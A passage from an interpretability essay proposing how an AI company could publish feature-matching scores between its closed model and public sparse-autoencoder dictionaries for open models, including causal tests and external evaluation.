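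The matching methods all need a model's activations on each token, but a chat model returns only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Behavior is a poor substitute for activations. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models kept behaving alike although their internal representations weren't aligned. Models with identical features can also behave differently. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and therefore the same features, but Anthropic adds safeguards around Fable, so it refuses some requests that Mythos accepts.

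### Tests a laboratory could publish

A company could run the comparison itself and publish only the scores. One version would work as follows:

1. Outside researchers choose an open model, a public dictionary for it and a fixed set of texts, including rare and safety-related material.
2. The company runs its own model on the same texts, aligning the tokenizers by matching strings, and trains a dictionary on one layer near the middle.
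3. For each feature in the public dictionary, the company publishes the highest correlation with any of its own features.
4. It publishes the same scores for a second dictionary trained on the open model, and for randomly paired texts.
5. It searches in the other direction too, and publishes the share of its own features that have no match, without describing them.

The last step matters because the features that exist only in the closed model may be the most important, and a company could report how many there are without revealing what any of them represents.

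Suppose 60% of the public dictionary's features have a match above 0.7 in a second dictionary for the same open model, and 45% have one in the closed model. The closed model's match rate would be three quarters of the same-model rate, which would be good evidence that common features carry over. If only 5% of the safety-related features had a match in the closed model, people would know not to rely on open-model labels for them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that measured similarity depends on the input data as well as the models, so the scores should be broken down by type of text.

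Such scores would reveal little about the architecture. If the company reports them for only one layer, they don't include the width of the residual stream, the number of layers or the number of experts. And if architecture affects the average correlation as little as it did for Mamba, nobody could infer the design from the average.

A company could also use Ognev and colleagues' method to attach its model to a public shared dictionary. It could keep the new encoder and decoder private and publish how well the public labels predict where the features fire. This would test whether the labels carry over to the company's model, and nobody would have to match two separate dictionaries.

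To test whether matched features play the same causal role, the company could amplify or suppress a set of them in both models and have judges rate how similar the effects are, with random features as a control. This would take more work than matching features, but causal role matters most to anyone who wants to predict or change a closed model's behavior.

The comparison would still have two weaknesses. First, no company is likely to train a second frontier model to measure how much a new seed changes the features, so no one could tell exactly how much of any mismatch came from the seed. Two smaller models from the same family, trained with different seeds, could give a rough estimate. Second, outsiders would have to trust the company's figures. Anthropic already has external evaluators test its models before release, and under a similar arrangement, an evaluator with access to activations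 could run the comparison independently.
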